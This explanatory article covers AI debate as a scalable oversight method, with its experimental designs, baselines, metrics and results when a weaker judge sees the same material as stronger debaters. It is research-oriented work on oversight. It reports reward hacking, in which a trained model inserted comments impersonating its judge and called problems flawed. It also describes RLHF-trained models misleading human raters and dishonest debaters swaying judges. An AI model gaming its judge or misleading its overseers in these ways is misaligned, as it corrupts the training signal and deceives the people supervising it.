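# AI debate when the judge sees the same material but is less capable

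## What debate is for, and why early tests hid a text from the judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot reliably answer themselves. Two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Most of the clear successes since then come from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results are weaker when the judge sees the same material but is less capable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the record in that setting as showing that debate does not consistently beat a judge who answers directly.

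### The supervision problem

Developers train language models partly on judgements of the models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the rating. Either way, the trained model gets better at whatever the judge rewards.

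Supervision works as long as the judge can recognise a good answer, even one the judge could not have produced. A person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it did one. Other outputs are harder to check. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives some examples: checking a graduate-level physics solution takes expertise, checking a literature review takes time, and spotting a race condition in code (a fault that depends on the order in which processes run) takes careful reasoning. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to keep supervision accurate as models become more capable than their supervisors.

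A judge who misses errors during training also rewards them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, showed this on competition-style mathematics. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined, so a developer without an answer key would have seen only steady improvement. In what researchers call reward hacking, the model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, write in an authoritative tone and declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

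The evidence on human judges is less secure. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that after RLHF, people working under time limits approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that it cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and that the reward model was never given the passage. In the one setting they re-ran, with a newer model and the missing text restored, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an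 incentive to mislead. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training.

### How a debate runs

In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.

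Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. At each step the judge learns a fact they might have missed, and the debaters never have to list everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. They follow one line of dispute, each choosing replies in order to win. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot assess an expert's move but can watch two experts finish the game and count the score.

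Debate relies on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, because its opponent will look for its weakest claim, and models that practise against copies of themselves should gradually become more honest. Irving and colleagues support the idea with a formal argument from complexity theory, but they treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested with real judges and models.

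Most later experiments use a more rigid format. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran theirs as follows:

1. The experimenters take a question with a known answer and pair the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.
2. They assign one answer to each of two copies of the same model.
3. In each of three rounds, both debaters write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Each also has a private scratchpad.
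4. The judge receives the question, the two answers and the transcript of the arguments, and picks an answer.

The main measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Guessing gives 50%. Model judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the experimenters had them judge every transcript twice, with the order of the debaters reversed the second time.

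In the original proposal, both debaters choose their answers and may even agree. Experimenters instead assign the sides to test whether the correct answer wins when a debater argues hard against it. But training discourages current models from defending falsehoods, and Khan and colleagues found that a model assigned the wrong answer would often concede. Concessions raise judge accuracy without showing anything about debate, because the judge only has to notice that one side gave in.

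These experiments also mostly use debaters with no training in debate. Judge accuracy is therefore a proxy for whether the verdicts would make a good training signal, which is what a developer wants to know.

### Consultancy and direct answering

A judge accuracy of 80% could be excellent or poor, depending on how accurate the judge would have been without debate. Experiments compare debate with two baselines, and it matters a lot which one debate beats.

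*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions before deciding whether to believe the consultant. The experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person also hears from one possibly unreliable source, with no opponent to point out errors. To keep the comparison with debate fair, they gave the consultant twice as much space per turn as a single debater. If debate beats consultancy, the judge is better off hearing two opposed advocates than one who may be lying.

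That baseline is fairly easy to beat. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, whatever the judge knew about the subject, and model judges do lean that way. The untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge that Arnesen and colleagues tested sided with the consultant 72% of the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes the baseline artificially weak. They prefer open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it would choose.

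Debate can beat consultancy even if the debaters' rebuttals add little. Arnesen and colleagues broke down debate's advantage on a reading test. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, gave 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together, though neither consultant had seen the other's, gave 75%, and full debate gave 77%. Most of the nine-point advantage came from hearing a case for each answer, and the debaters' replies to each other could explain only the remaining two points.

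Direct answering is the simpler baseline, in which the judge gets the question and the two answers but no arguments. If the judge does better with a debate, the debate gave the judge something the judge did not already have. Carro and colleagues point out that this baseline also controls for prior knowledge, since the question may have been in a model judge's training data and a human judge may already know the answer. Suppose a judge scores 60% with a consultant, 75% with a debate and 80% alone (invented figures). Debate beats consultancy by 15 points, but a supervisor would do better to ignore the debaters.

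Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, would count a clear win over direct answering as strong evidence for debate. On reading tests, they would also like debate to match the performance of a judge who has read the text.

### Why the experimenters hid the text

Testing debate properly requires debaters who are more capable than the judge. In 2018 that was hard to arrange, because existing systems were weaker than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, as a stand-in for greater ability. Their first test used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, committed to different digits and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels,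 while the honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the six pixels were chosen in debate.

For debates in ordinary language, researchers used QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. They usually chose its science-fiction short stories, because a judge can rarely guess the plot of an invented story from general knowledge. In the first attempts, in 2022, human debaters spoke once or twice each, and the debates did not significantly help judges. Michael and colleagues then ran longer debates, mostly with members of New York University's debate team, and judges reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for consultancy. With GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

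Khan and colleagues obtained the result with models on both sides. Their debaters, versions of GPT-4-Turbo, had the full story, typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The judges never saw the story, but they did see quotations that a simple program had checked against it. Debaters put quotation tags around each passage they cited. The program removed punctuation and capitals from both the passage and the story, then marked the quotation as verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it didn't. Khan and colleagues instructed the judges to trust only verified quotations. A debater could still quote selectively, but could not pass off an invented line as part of the story.

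| What the judge had | Accuracy, model judges | Accuracy, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only (direct answering) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered roughly 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing it. Judge accuracy rose further when debaters drafted several arguments and kept the one that a separate model found most convincing, but it fell when consultants did the same.

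These are large gains over both baselines, and much of the improvement seems to come from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them, model judges became less accurate. When they allowed only quotations, accuracy rose above that of the normal debate, which means that the debaters' own arguments were on balance helping the dishonest side. Thirteen of the sixteen human judges who answered a survey question about this said they relied mostly on quotations. In two thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the gain in such experiments comes from retrieving evidence for the judge, not from making the judge better at checking an argument.

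Khan and colleagues had good practical reasons to hide the story from the judge. They had tried debates without hiding anything and made little progress. They argue that a judge who can see everything can rely on its own expertise and ignore the transcript, whereas a judge without the story has to use what the debaters provide. Hiding the story also let them use the most capable model available as the judge. The dishonest debater was also less likely to give up, because a long story contains many passages that seem to support a wrong answer.

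But a missing text is an unusual handicap, because a debater can repair it by quoting the right sentence, and software can verify that the quotation is genuine. A quotation is not enough for a judge who cannot follow a derivation in quantum mechanics. Both debaters may quote the same equation correctly and disagree about what follows from it, and the judge needs some of the missing skill to see who is right. Such a judge also usually starts with an opinion that is better than chance, unlike the model judges above, which did no better than a coin toss without help, so arguments can talk the judge out of a correct answer as well as a wrong one.

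The experimenters also raise versions of this worry. Khan and colleagues note that stronger models may in future differ from their judges in reasoning ability and may hold knowledge they cannot easily cite. Arnesen and colleagues concede that a hidden text may be a poor proxy for gaps in reasoning. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2024 study, call the judge in these tests artificially limited. They expect the lasting differences between people and superhuman systems to include mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. A fairer test would show the judge everything the debaters see and rely on a capability gap, a difference in ability between the debaters and the judge. It would measure whether debate still helps the judge then.

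## How experimenters make debaters more capable than the judge

### Three handicaps

Debaters can have an advantage over the judge because they see a text the judge can't, know relevant facts the judge doesn't, or reason better. The QuALITY experiments relied on the judge not seeing the text. When the judge sees the same material, only the other two advantages are possible. A knowledge gap consists of facts that a debater has learned and the judge hasn't, while a reasoning gap is the debater's greater skill at working through what both can see.

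Whether a judge can check the debaters' claims depends partly on whether it lacks their knowledge or only their reasoning ability. Suppose a chemistry question depends on which of two bonds a reagent attacks. One debater can state the missing fact, but its opponent can assert the opposite just as confidently, and a judge who knows no chemistry has nothing to check either claim against. In a logic puzzle, the judge can read all the premises, so it may still be able to check the one step the debaters dispute, even if it could not have found the whole solution.

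Few tasks give the judge only one handicap. The table lists six of the nine tasks in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, plus the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The table's division between facts and reasoning is approximate.

| Task | Material | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about a long story that only the debaters can read | The text |
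| GPQA with a hidden explanation | Graduate-level science, with an expert's explanation that only the debaters can read | The text, as well as facts and reasoning |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | Facts and reasoning |
| MMLU | High-school and college questions on many subjects | Facts and reasoning, in proportions that vary by subject |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in mathematics | Mostly reasoning |
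| ARC-AGI-2 | Coloured grids, where the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid | Almost entirely reasoning |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic problems | Almost entirely reasoning |

GPQA appears twice because Kenton and colleagues wanted to compare the same questions with and without a hidden text. At the other extreme, each PrOntoQA problem gives premises in simple sentences, such as "Fae is a cat", and a conclusion to test, for instance that Fae is not herbivorous. A program generates the premises, so knowledge of real cats doesn't help.

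### Sandwiching, model pairs and non-experts

To test a method for supervising a model that outperforms its supervisors, experimenters need a way to know whether the supervision worked. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design now called sandwiching. The experimenters choose a task on which the model's ability lies between that of a weaker and a stronger group of people. The weaker group works with the model, using the method being tested, and tries to match the stronger group's performance. For example, laypeople might supervise a model that gives medical advice, while doctors assess the result.

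In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment around tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models both fail. Participants answered questions from MMLU and a time-limited version of QuALITY, and could chat with an unreliable AI assistant before answering. The time limit handicaps readers less than hiding the text would, because they can look up any passage but cannot read the whole story.

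Most debate experiments simplify the sandwiching setup by replacing the specialists with an answer key, and many also replace the weaker people with a weaker model. Kenton and colleagues did both to save money and run more experiments. Without specialists, nobody in the experiment can notice when the answer key is wrong.

In principle, experimenters can simply pair a stronger model as debater with a weaker one as judge. In an early attempt, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate with Claude 2 as the judge. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater, with Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as weaker judges. They also had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge debates between copies of itself, an arrangement Khan and colleagues call symmetric. This can show whether a model improves its own answers by debating, but it has little bearing on whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model.

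Elasky and colleagues mostly paired a newer or larger model with an older or smaller one from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, or Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B (122 billion and 35 billion parameters). Models from one family probably learned from similar data, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the models' mistakes may be highly correlated. The weaker model, as judge, could therefore miss the same errors that the stronger model makes.

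The size of the capability gap between a given debater and judge is harder to establish. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and relied on public leaderboards to show that it was more capable than the judges, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.2. They argue that leaderboards capture a broad notion of capability, including persuasiveness, but acknowledge that the measure is limited. A debater that leads on a leaderboard may be only slightly better than the judge at the experiment's questions. GPT-5.2 picked the correct statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, which left limited room for a debater to do better. Having both models answer the experiment's questions and comparing their scores would measure the gap more directly.

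That comparison also depends on how much each model is allowed to reason before it answers. Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters private space to reason, but by default they told the judge to give only an answer. Khan and colleagues recommend a more demanding baseline for these experiments, in which the judge sees example questions or reasons step by step before answering. The difference probably matters most in mathematics. A judge that answers without working will look weaker than it is, and some of the improvement credited to debate may come from working the judge could have done alone.

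The other option is to recruit judges who lack expertise. Carro and colleagues did this with questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. These judges mainly lack knowledge of the facts.

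### GPQA and the shrinking gap

GPQA looked like an ideal test for debate when David Rein and colleagues released it in 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and tried to make them "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts scored only 34%, although they spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes. A harder subset, GPQA Diamond, has the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

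At that point the questions were too hard for the debaters. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA with GPT-4 and had the impression that GPT-4 lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively. Stronger models fixed this but introduced a different problem.

In September 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its general index of model ability because it was saturated, meaning that leading models now score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, at 95.3%, a difference of about two of the 198 questions. If GPT-6 Astra debated these questions with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the judge would have almost nothing to gain. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another public ranking, has also stopped adding new models because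 of saturation, and the research group Epoch AI considers many classic benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding saturated too.

Experimenters can restore the capability gap between debaters and judge by using a much weaker judge, but that judge may be unable to follow the arguments. They can also use harder questions. Elasky and colleagues discarded the logic sets ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves, the original ARC-AGI puzzles and the coding set HumanEval+ because their models already scored near the maximum on all four. They instead used ARC-AGI-2, the programming problems in CodeContests+ and three sets of difficult competition mathematics.

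Saturation narrows the gap between models and people much less than the gap between models. Non-experts with web access scored 34% on GPQA, far below the models' 96%, although the 34% covers a broader set of questions. A saturated benchmark can therefore be useless when the judge is a recent model but still suitable when the judges are human.

### From four options to two

Debates usually have two sides, so experimenters reduce a multiple-choice question to the correct answer and one wrong answer. With four original options, this raises the score from guessing from 25% to 50%, which narrows the gap between a stronger and a weaker model even if neither model improves. Suppose a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 with four options and *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 with two. On this assumption, GPT-4's 39% on GPQA Diamond corresponds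 to a *k* of about 0.19 and a two-option score of 59%. GPT-6 Astra's score would rise only from 96.3% to 97.5%. The gap between them would fall from 57 points to 38, and any other gap would also shrink by a third.

The choice of wrong answer can matter even more. Kenton and colleagues picked one at random from the available options. Khan and colleagues, working with QuALITY, used the "best distractor", the wrong answer that human annotators had rated the most tempting. Imagine a judge who can always rule out two of the three wrong options but cannot decide between the correct answer and the best distractor:

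- With all four options, the judge scores 50%.
- With the correct answer and the best distractor, the judge still scores 50%.
- With the correct answer and a random wrong one, two thirds of the questions become trivial, and the judge scores 83%.

The judge knows the same amount in each case. At 83%, a debate can add much less, and an experiment could find no benefit simply because the wrong answers were too easy to dismiss.

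A weak wrong answer also weakens the debate. The concessions that Khan and colleagues saw were a particular problem on datasets such as MMLU, where a debater might invent a derivation of its assigned answer and then admit the error it had just introduced.

GSM8K provides only the correct number for each problem, so Kenton and colleagues had to create the wrong options. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 short programs for each problem, ran them, and kept one that produced the right number and one that did not. The judge compares these two programs, and the faulty one contains a mistake that a model actually made. For PrOntoQA, they negated the statements in the correct chain of reasoning, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. These errors are probably easier to spot, because a negated statement may directly contradict a premise that the judge can read.

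Elasky and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the pair of answers. A strong model, the proposer, writes one solution, a critic says whether it is right, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The wrong answers are then the strong model's own mistakes, which are closer to what a supervisor would face. But right and wrong solutions are no longer equally common. The stronger proposers were right 55–78% of the time, so a judge who approved everything would score above 50% accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which penalises blanket approval, instead of accuracy.

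### Faulty answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, the debater assigned to the "incorrect" side is defending the truth, and a judge who agrees with it is marked wrong. Debate therefore scores lower on such questions when it works better. Elasky and colleagues found that machine-generated labels were often wrong. They dropped the coding sets BigCodeBench and APPS and the mathematics set OMNI-Math because of the quality of their answers, and improved the labels of one of the mathematics sets they kept.

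Well-known benchmarks have the same defect. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) cites an estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and among the best afterwards. When all models score above 90%, errors that would hardly matter at 60% can determine the ranking.

GPQA Diamond was checked more carefully, but its top scorer now misses only about seven of the 198 questions, so a few flawed questions could account for many of those misses. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious questions by hand and found independent evidence that the labeled answer to one was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

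Experimenters cannot rely on the strongest models alone to find these labeling errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identified six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions on which weaker models tend to answer almost at random, while stronger ones converge on the same plausible answer that is marked wrong. Either a faulty label or a good question with a well-designed trap would produce this pattern. If the label is right, the stronger model does worse than guessing on that question, so using it as a debater reverses the intended capability gap.

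### Performance gap recovered

An improvement of five points means more when the judge could have gained only six than when it could have gained forty. To allow for this, Khan and colleagues use a ratio from a 2023 study by Collin Burns and colleagues on training strong models with weak supervision:

**performance gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − judge alone) / (ceiling − judge alone)**

The protocol is the method being tested, such as debate or consultancy. A result of 0% means the protocol did not help, 100% means it closed the gap, and a negative result means the judge would have done better alone. In the hidden-text setting, the ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who reads the story. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the protocol recovered roughly 60% of the gap, calculated as (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48).

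When the judge already sees all the material, the accuracy of a judge with full access can't serve as the ceiling. It is the same as the accuracy of the judge alone, so there is no gap for debate to close. One substitute is the strong model's own accuracy, which a judge would match by always copying its answer. This is a natural target, though debate could in principle exceed it if an opponent exposed mistakes that the strong model makes when answering alone. The alternative is to measure against the true labels, which puts the ceiling at 100%. The choice can change the result considerably. If a judge scores 70% alone and 76% with debate, and the strong model scores 82%, debate has recovered 50% of the gap to the strong model but only 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

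The ratio also becomes unstable as the gap narrows. Here are two invented experiments with 200 questions each, using the strong model's accuracy as the ceiling:

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 50% | 80% |
| Judge with debate | 70% | 82% |
| Strong model | 90% | 84% |
| Performance gap recovered | 50% | 50% |
| Approximate 95% range | 34% to 66% | −83% to 183% |

The ranges allow only for sampling error in the debate score and treat the two baselines as exact. With the wide gap, debate clearly helped. With the narrow gap, the same ratio is compatible with debate seriously harming the judge's accuracy or raising it above the strong model's. The strong model answers only eight more questions correctly than the judge does alone, so four more correct verdicts would raise the ratio to 100% and four fewer would reduce it to zero. When the gap is this narrow, the three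 accuracies, with their error margins, are more informative than the ratio.

Faulty labels make the problem worse. Suppose four of the 200 labels in the narrow-gap experiment are wrong, and on those questions the strong model gave the true answer while the unaided judge gave the key's wrong answer. Correcting the key raises the strong model's score from 168 to 172 and lowers the judge's from 160 to 156, which doubles the gap to 16 questions. If debate persuaded the judge of the true answer on all four, the judge's score with debate rises from 164 to 168 and the ratio becomes 75%. If debate left those four answers unchanged, the score with debate falls to 160 and the ratio becomes 25%.

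## Results on science, mathematics and logic questions

In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers ran debates in which the judge could read everything the debaters could, and a third group repeated part of the work. Debate usually beat consultancy but rarely beat a judge who answered alone, a pattern that later studies have tried to explain or improve on. The models in these experiments ranged from GPT-4 down to an open model with 7 billion parameters, and are now several generations old.

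### GPT-4 as debater and judge

Before they settled on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten public benchmarks, including MMLU. Two copies of GPT-4 argued for different answers and a third judged. They compared the results with the best score a single GPT-4 reached by any of four methods: answering at once, answering after seeing five examples, reasoning step by step, or writing a plan and following it.

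Debate scored lower than the best of the four other methods on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to draw out falsehoods that models pick up from people, such as popular misconceptions. An opponent may help there by naming the misconception, but one success in ten could also be luck. The comparison is slightly unfair to debate, because the highest of four noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. But all four methods use much less compute than a debate, so a user would have little reason to prefer debate even if the scores were equal.

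GPT-4 already scored above 70% on all ten benchmarks without any examples, which left limited room for debate to help the judge. Khan and colleagues wondered whether debate would do better on questions the judge found hard, so they tried GPQA, but there the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to help.

These tests used the same model as debater and judge, so they provide little evidence about supervision. Khan and colleagues therefore also ran tests that kept GPT-4 as the debater but used the weaker Claude 2 as the judge. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better after reading GPT-4's arguments than when it answered directly with no examples. This lack of any gain is more discouraging because debaters assigned a wrong answer on MMLU often conceded, which should have made the judge's job easier.

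Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments for debate to help, and they recommended trying again with the next generation of models, especially on GPQA. They describe the trial only in one short passage of an appendix, so it is better evidence that debate failed to help than of how far it fell short.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test in 2024. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to models. Three tasks hid a text from the judge: QuALITY, GPQA with its expert explanation hidden, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Five showed the debaters and judge the same written material: GPQA, MMLU, GSM8K, PrOntoQA and TruthfulQA. The ninth, MMMU, has college-level questions with images that the debaters and judge could all see.

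The main debates were between two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro and followed Khan and colleagues' format of three rounds, with both sides writing up to 150 words at the same time. For each turn, a debater drafted four arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the one it found most persuasive. The judge saw no example questions and answered without writing out its reasoning. For consultancy, the experimenters ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong answer.

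Kenton and colleagues used a paired permutation test to decide whether a difference was more than chance. Suppose a judge has answered each question both alone and after a debate. If debate makes no difference, it shouldn't matter which of the two results is labelled "debate". The test randomly swaps the labels question by question and recalculates the gap in accuracy, repeating this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, and the researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant.

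| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, same written material |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Each cell combines all the tasks of its kind.

Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was more accurate alone than with debate transcripts. If it had ignored the transcripts, its accuracy would have stayed about the same, so the debates must have turned some of its correct answers into wrong ones. It also did not benefit when the text was hidden, even though it could then read verified passages it could not otherwise see. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it was probably too weak to learn much from any of these exchanges.

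GPT-3.5 is the only judge that showed a statistically significant gain from debate when nothing was hidden from the judge, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence. If debate had no effect on any of the four judges and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one judge would still show a significant difference about 19% of the time.

Gemini 1.0 Pro was about as good a judge as GPT-3.5, and its non-significant result doesn't show that debate was useless to it. The five tasks have 640 questions in total. Assuming a debate changes whether the judge is right on a quarter of them, an accuracy difference must reach about four points to be significant, or about nine points on a single task of 128 questions. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit of two or three points, so the difference in significance between the two judges may mean very little.

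Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after reading debates between copies of itself, much as GPT-4 had. It was the only judge that could process images, and its performance on the image questions did not differ significantly between debate and direct answering (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges for studying supervision, since Gemma 7B could hardly use the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no capability gap to overcome. With those two judges, debate brings a small benefit or none. This is a sensible way to choose among the four, but the conclusion then rests on two judges of similar ability and a single debater model. Results with newer models are also uneven. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic's arguments helped all but the weakest pairings on code and mathematics, while Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 became more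 accurate after debates and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently less so.

The tasks with hidden texts help explain why direct answering is hard to beat. Kenton and colleagues also let each judge read the hidden text and answer without debaters, and every judge did best that way. Even Gemma 7B, a weak model, did better when it read the source itself than when stronger models selected from it and argued about it. When nothing is hidden, a judge answering alone can already read all the material, so a debate has to improve on the answer the judge would reach from that.

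Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate, partly because they tested it only as a way of answering questions and didn't train any debaters. They also suspect that developers have tuned the judge models to answer questions directly, so fine-tuning the judges on some debates might help.

### Why debate beat consultancy

Debate consistently did better than consultancy, whether or not the experimenters hid a text from the judge. Researchers had previously shown this with models on QuALITY only. The image task is a partial exception. Kenton and colleagues say in the main text that consultancy did significantly worse than the other methods on this task, but in an appendix they say that the difference between consultancy and debate did not have a low p-value.

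Debate can beat consultancy in this way without giving the judge anything useful. In an invented example, a judge working alone is right 75% of the time. Hearing only an argument for the correct answer raises this to 90%, and hearing only an argument for the wrong answer lowers it to 40%. Consultants defend each answer equally often, so the judge averages 65% with consultancy. If the two arguments in a debate cancel out and leave the judge with its original opinion, it scores 75%, which is ten points above consultancy but the same as it scores alone. This resembles the result with Gemini 1.0 Pro.

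Kenton and colleagues accept that, for this reason, consultancy is probably a weak baseline. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) consider a win over consultancy worth knowing about, but of little use for identifying the best supervision method.

They also found a second weakness in consultancy when they tested it on grade-school mathematics. After reading one argument for one answer, their judge, GPT-4o-mini, could tell truthful advocates from lying ones about as well as it could without help. After a conversation with a consultant, it was far worse at this. Asking questions seems to have given the consultant more opportunities to persuade this judge, though in principle it should help a judge expose a liar. The judges in the nine-task study also questioned their consultants, so some of debate's advantage there may come from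 the same problem.

### When the model chooses its own answer

When sides are assigned, one debater argues for the wrong answer on every question. In training, a model would normally defend the answer it prefers, and the developer mainly cares whether the judge notices when that answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy and a matching format, open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose and its opponent must defend the other.

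Kenton and colleagues reused existing conversations for this. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, recorded its choice, and selected the consultancies in which the consultant happened to be defending that choice. In the debates, they treated the debater defending that choice as having chosen its side. They report that Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a text hidden from the judge, 84% of those where the judge saw the same written material, and 71% of those with images.

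In open consultancy, the judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Rewarding a model for convincing these judges would reinforce its mistakes along with its correct answers. In open debate, the judges were much better at spotting wrong choices, but they also rejected more right ones.

The overall scores hide most of this. With the strongest judge, accuracy on the tasks without hidden text was roughly the same in both formats. Kenton and colleagues report that the weaker judges were less accurate with open debate than with open consultancy. Because the model was right on 84% of the questions and wrong on only 16%, a judge who becomes one percentage point worse at accepting right answers has to become more than five points better at rejecting wrong ones to break even. The following invented figures show how large the difference can be:

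| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the model's answer when it is right | 90% | 82% |
| Judge accepts the model's answer when it is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 77% | 75% |

In this example, the judge's accuracy is two percentage points lower with open debate than with open consultancy, but the judge catches 40% of the model's errors instead of 10%. Open debate also gives the model an incentive to answer correctly, because the judge approves right answers 22 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With open consultancy, the judge approves 90% of right and wrong answers alike.

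A judge that accepted every answer would do better than either, at 84%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use this to argue against measuring a method by the judge's accuracy. In their OpenTrust protocol, the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of GSM8K problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would beat almost any method that relies on a weak judge's own opinion. But OpenTrust involves no supervision, and it would fail completely if the model began to choose wrong answers on purpose.

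Consultants fooled judges more often when defending a wrong answer they had chosen than when assigned one. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that the questions a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than average. This can't explain why judges catch more errors in open debate than in open consultancy, because both use the same questions and the same answers chosen by the model.

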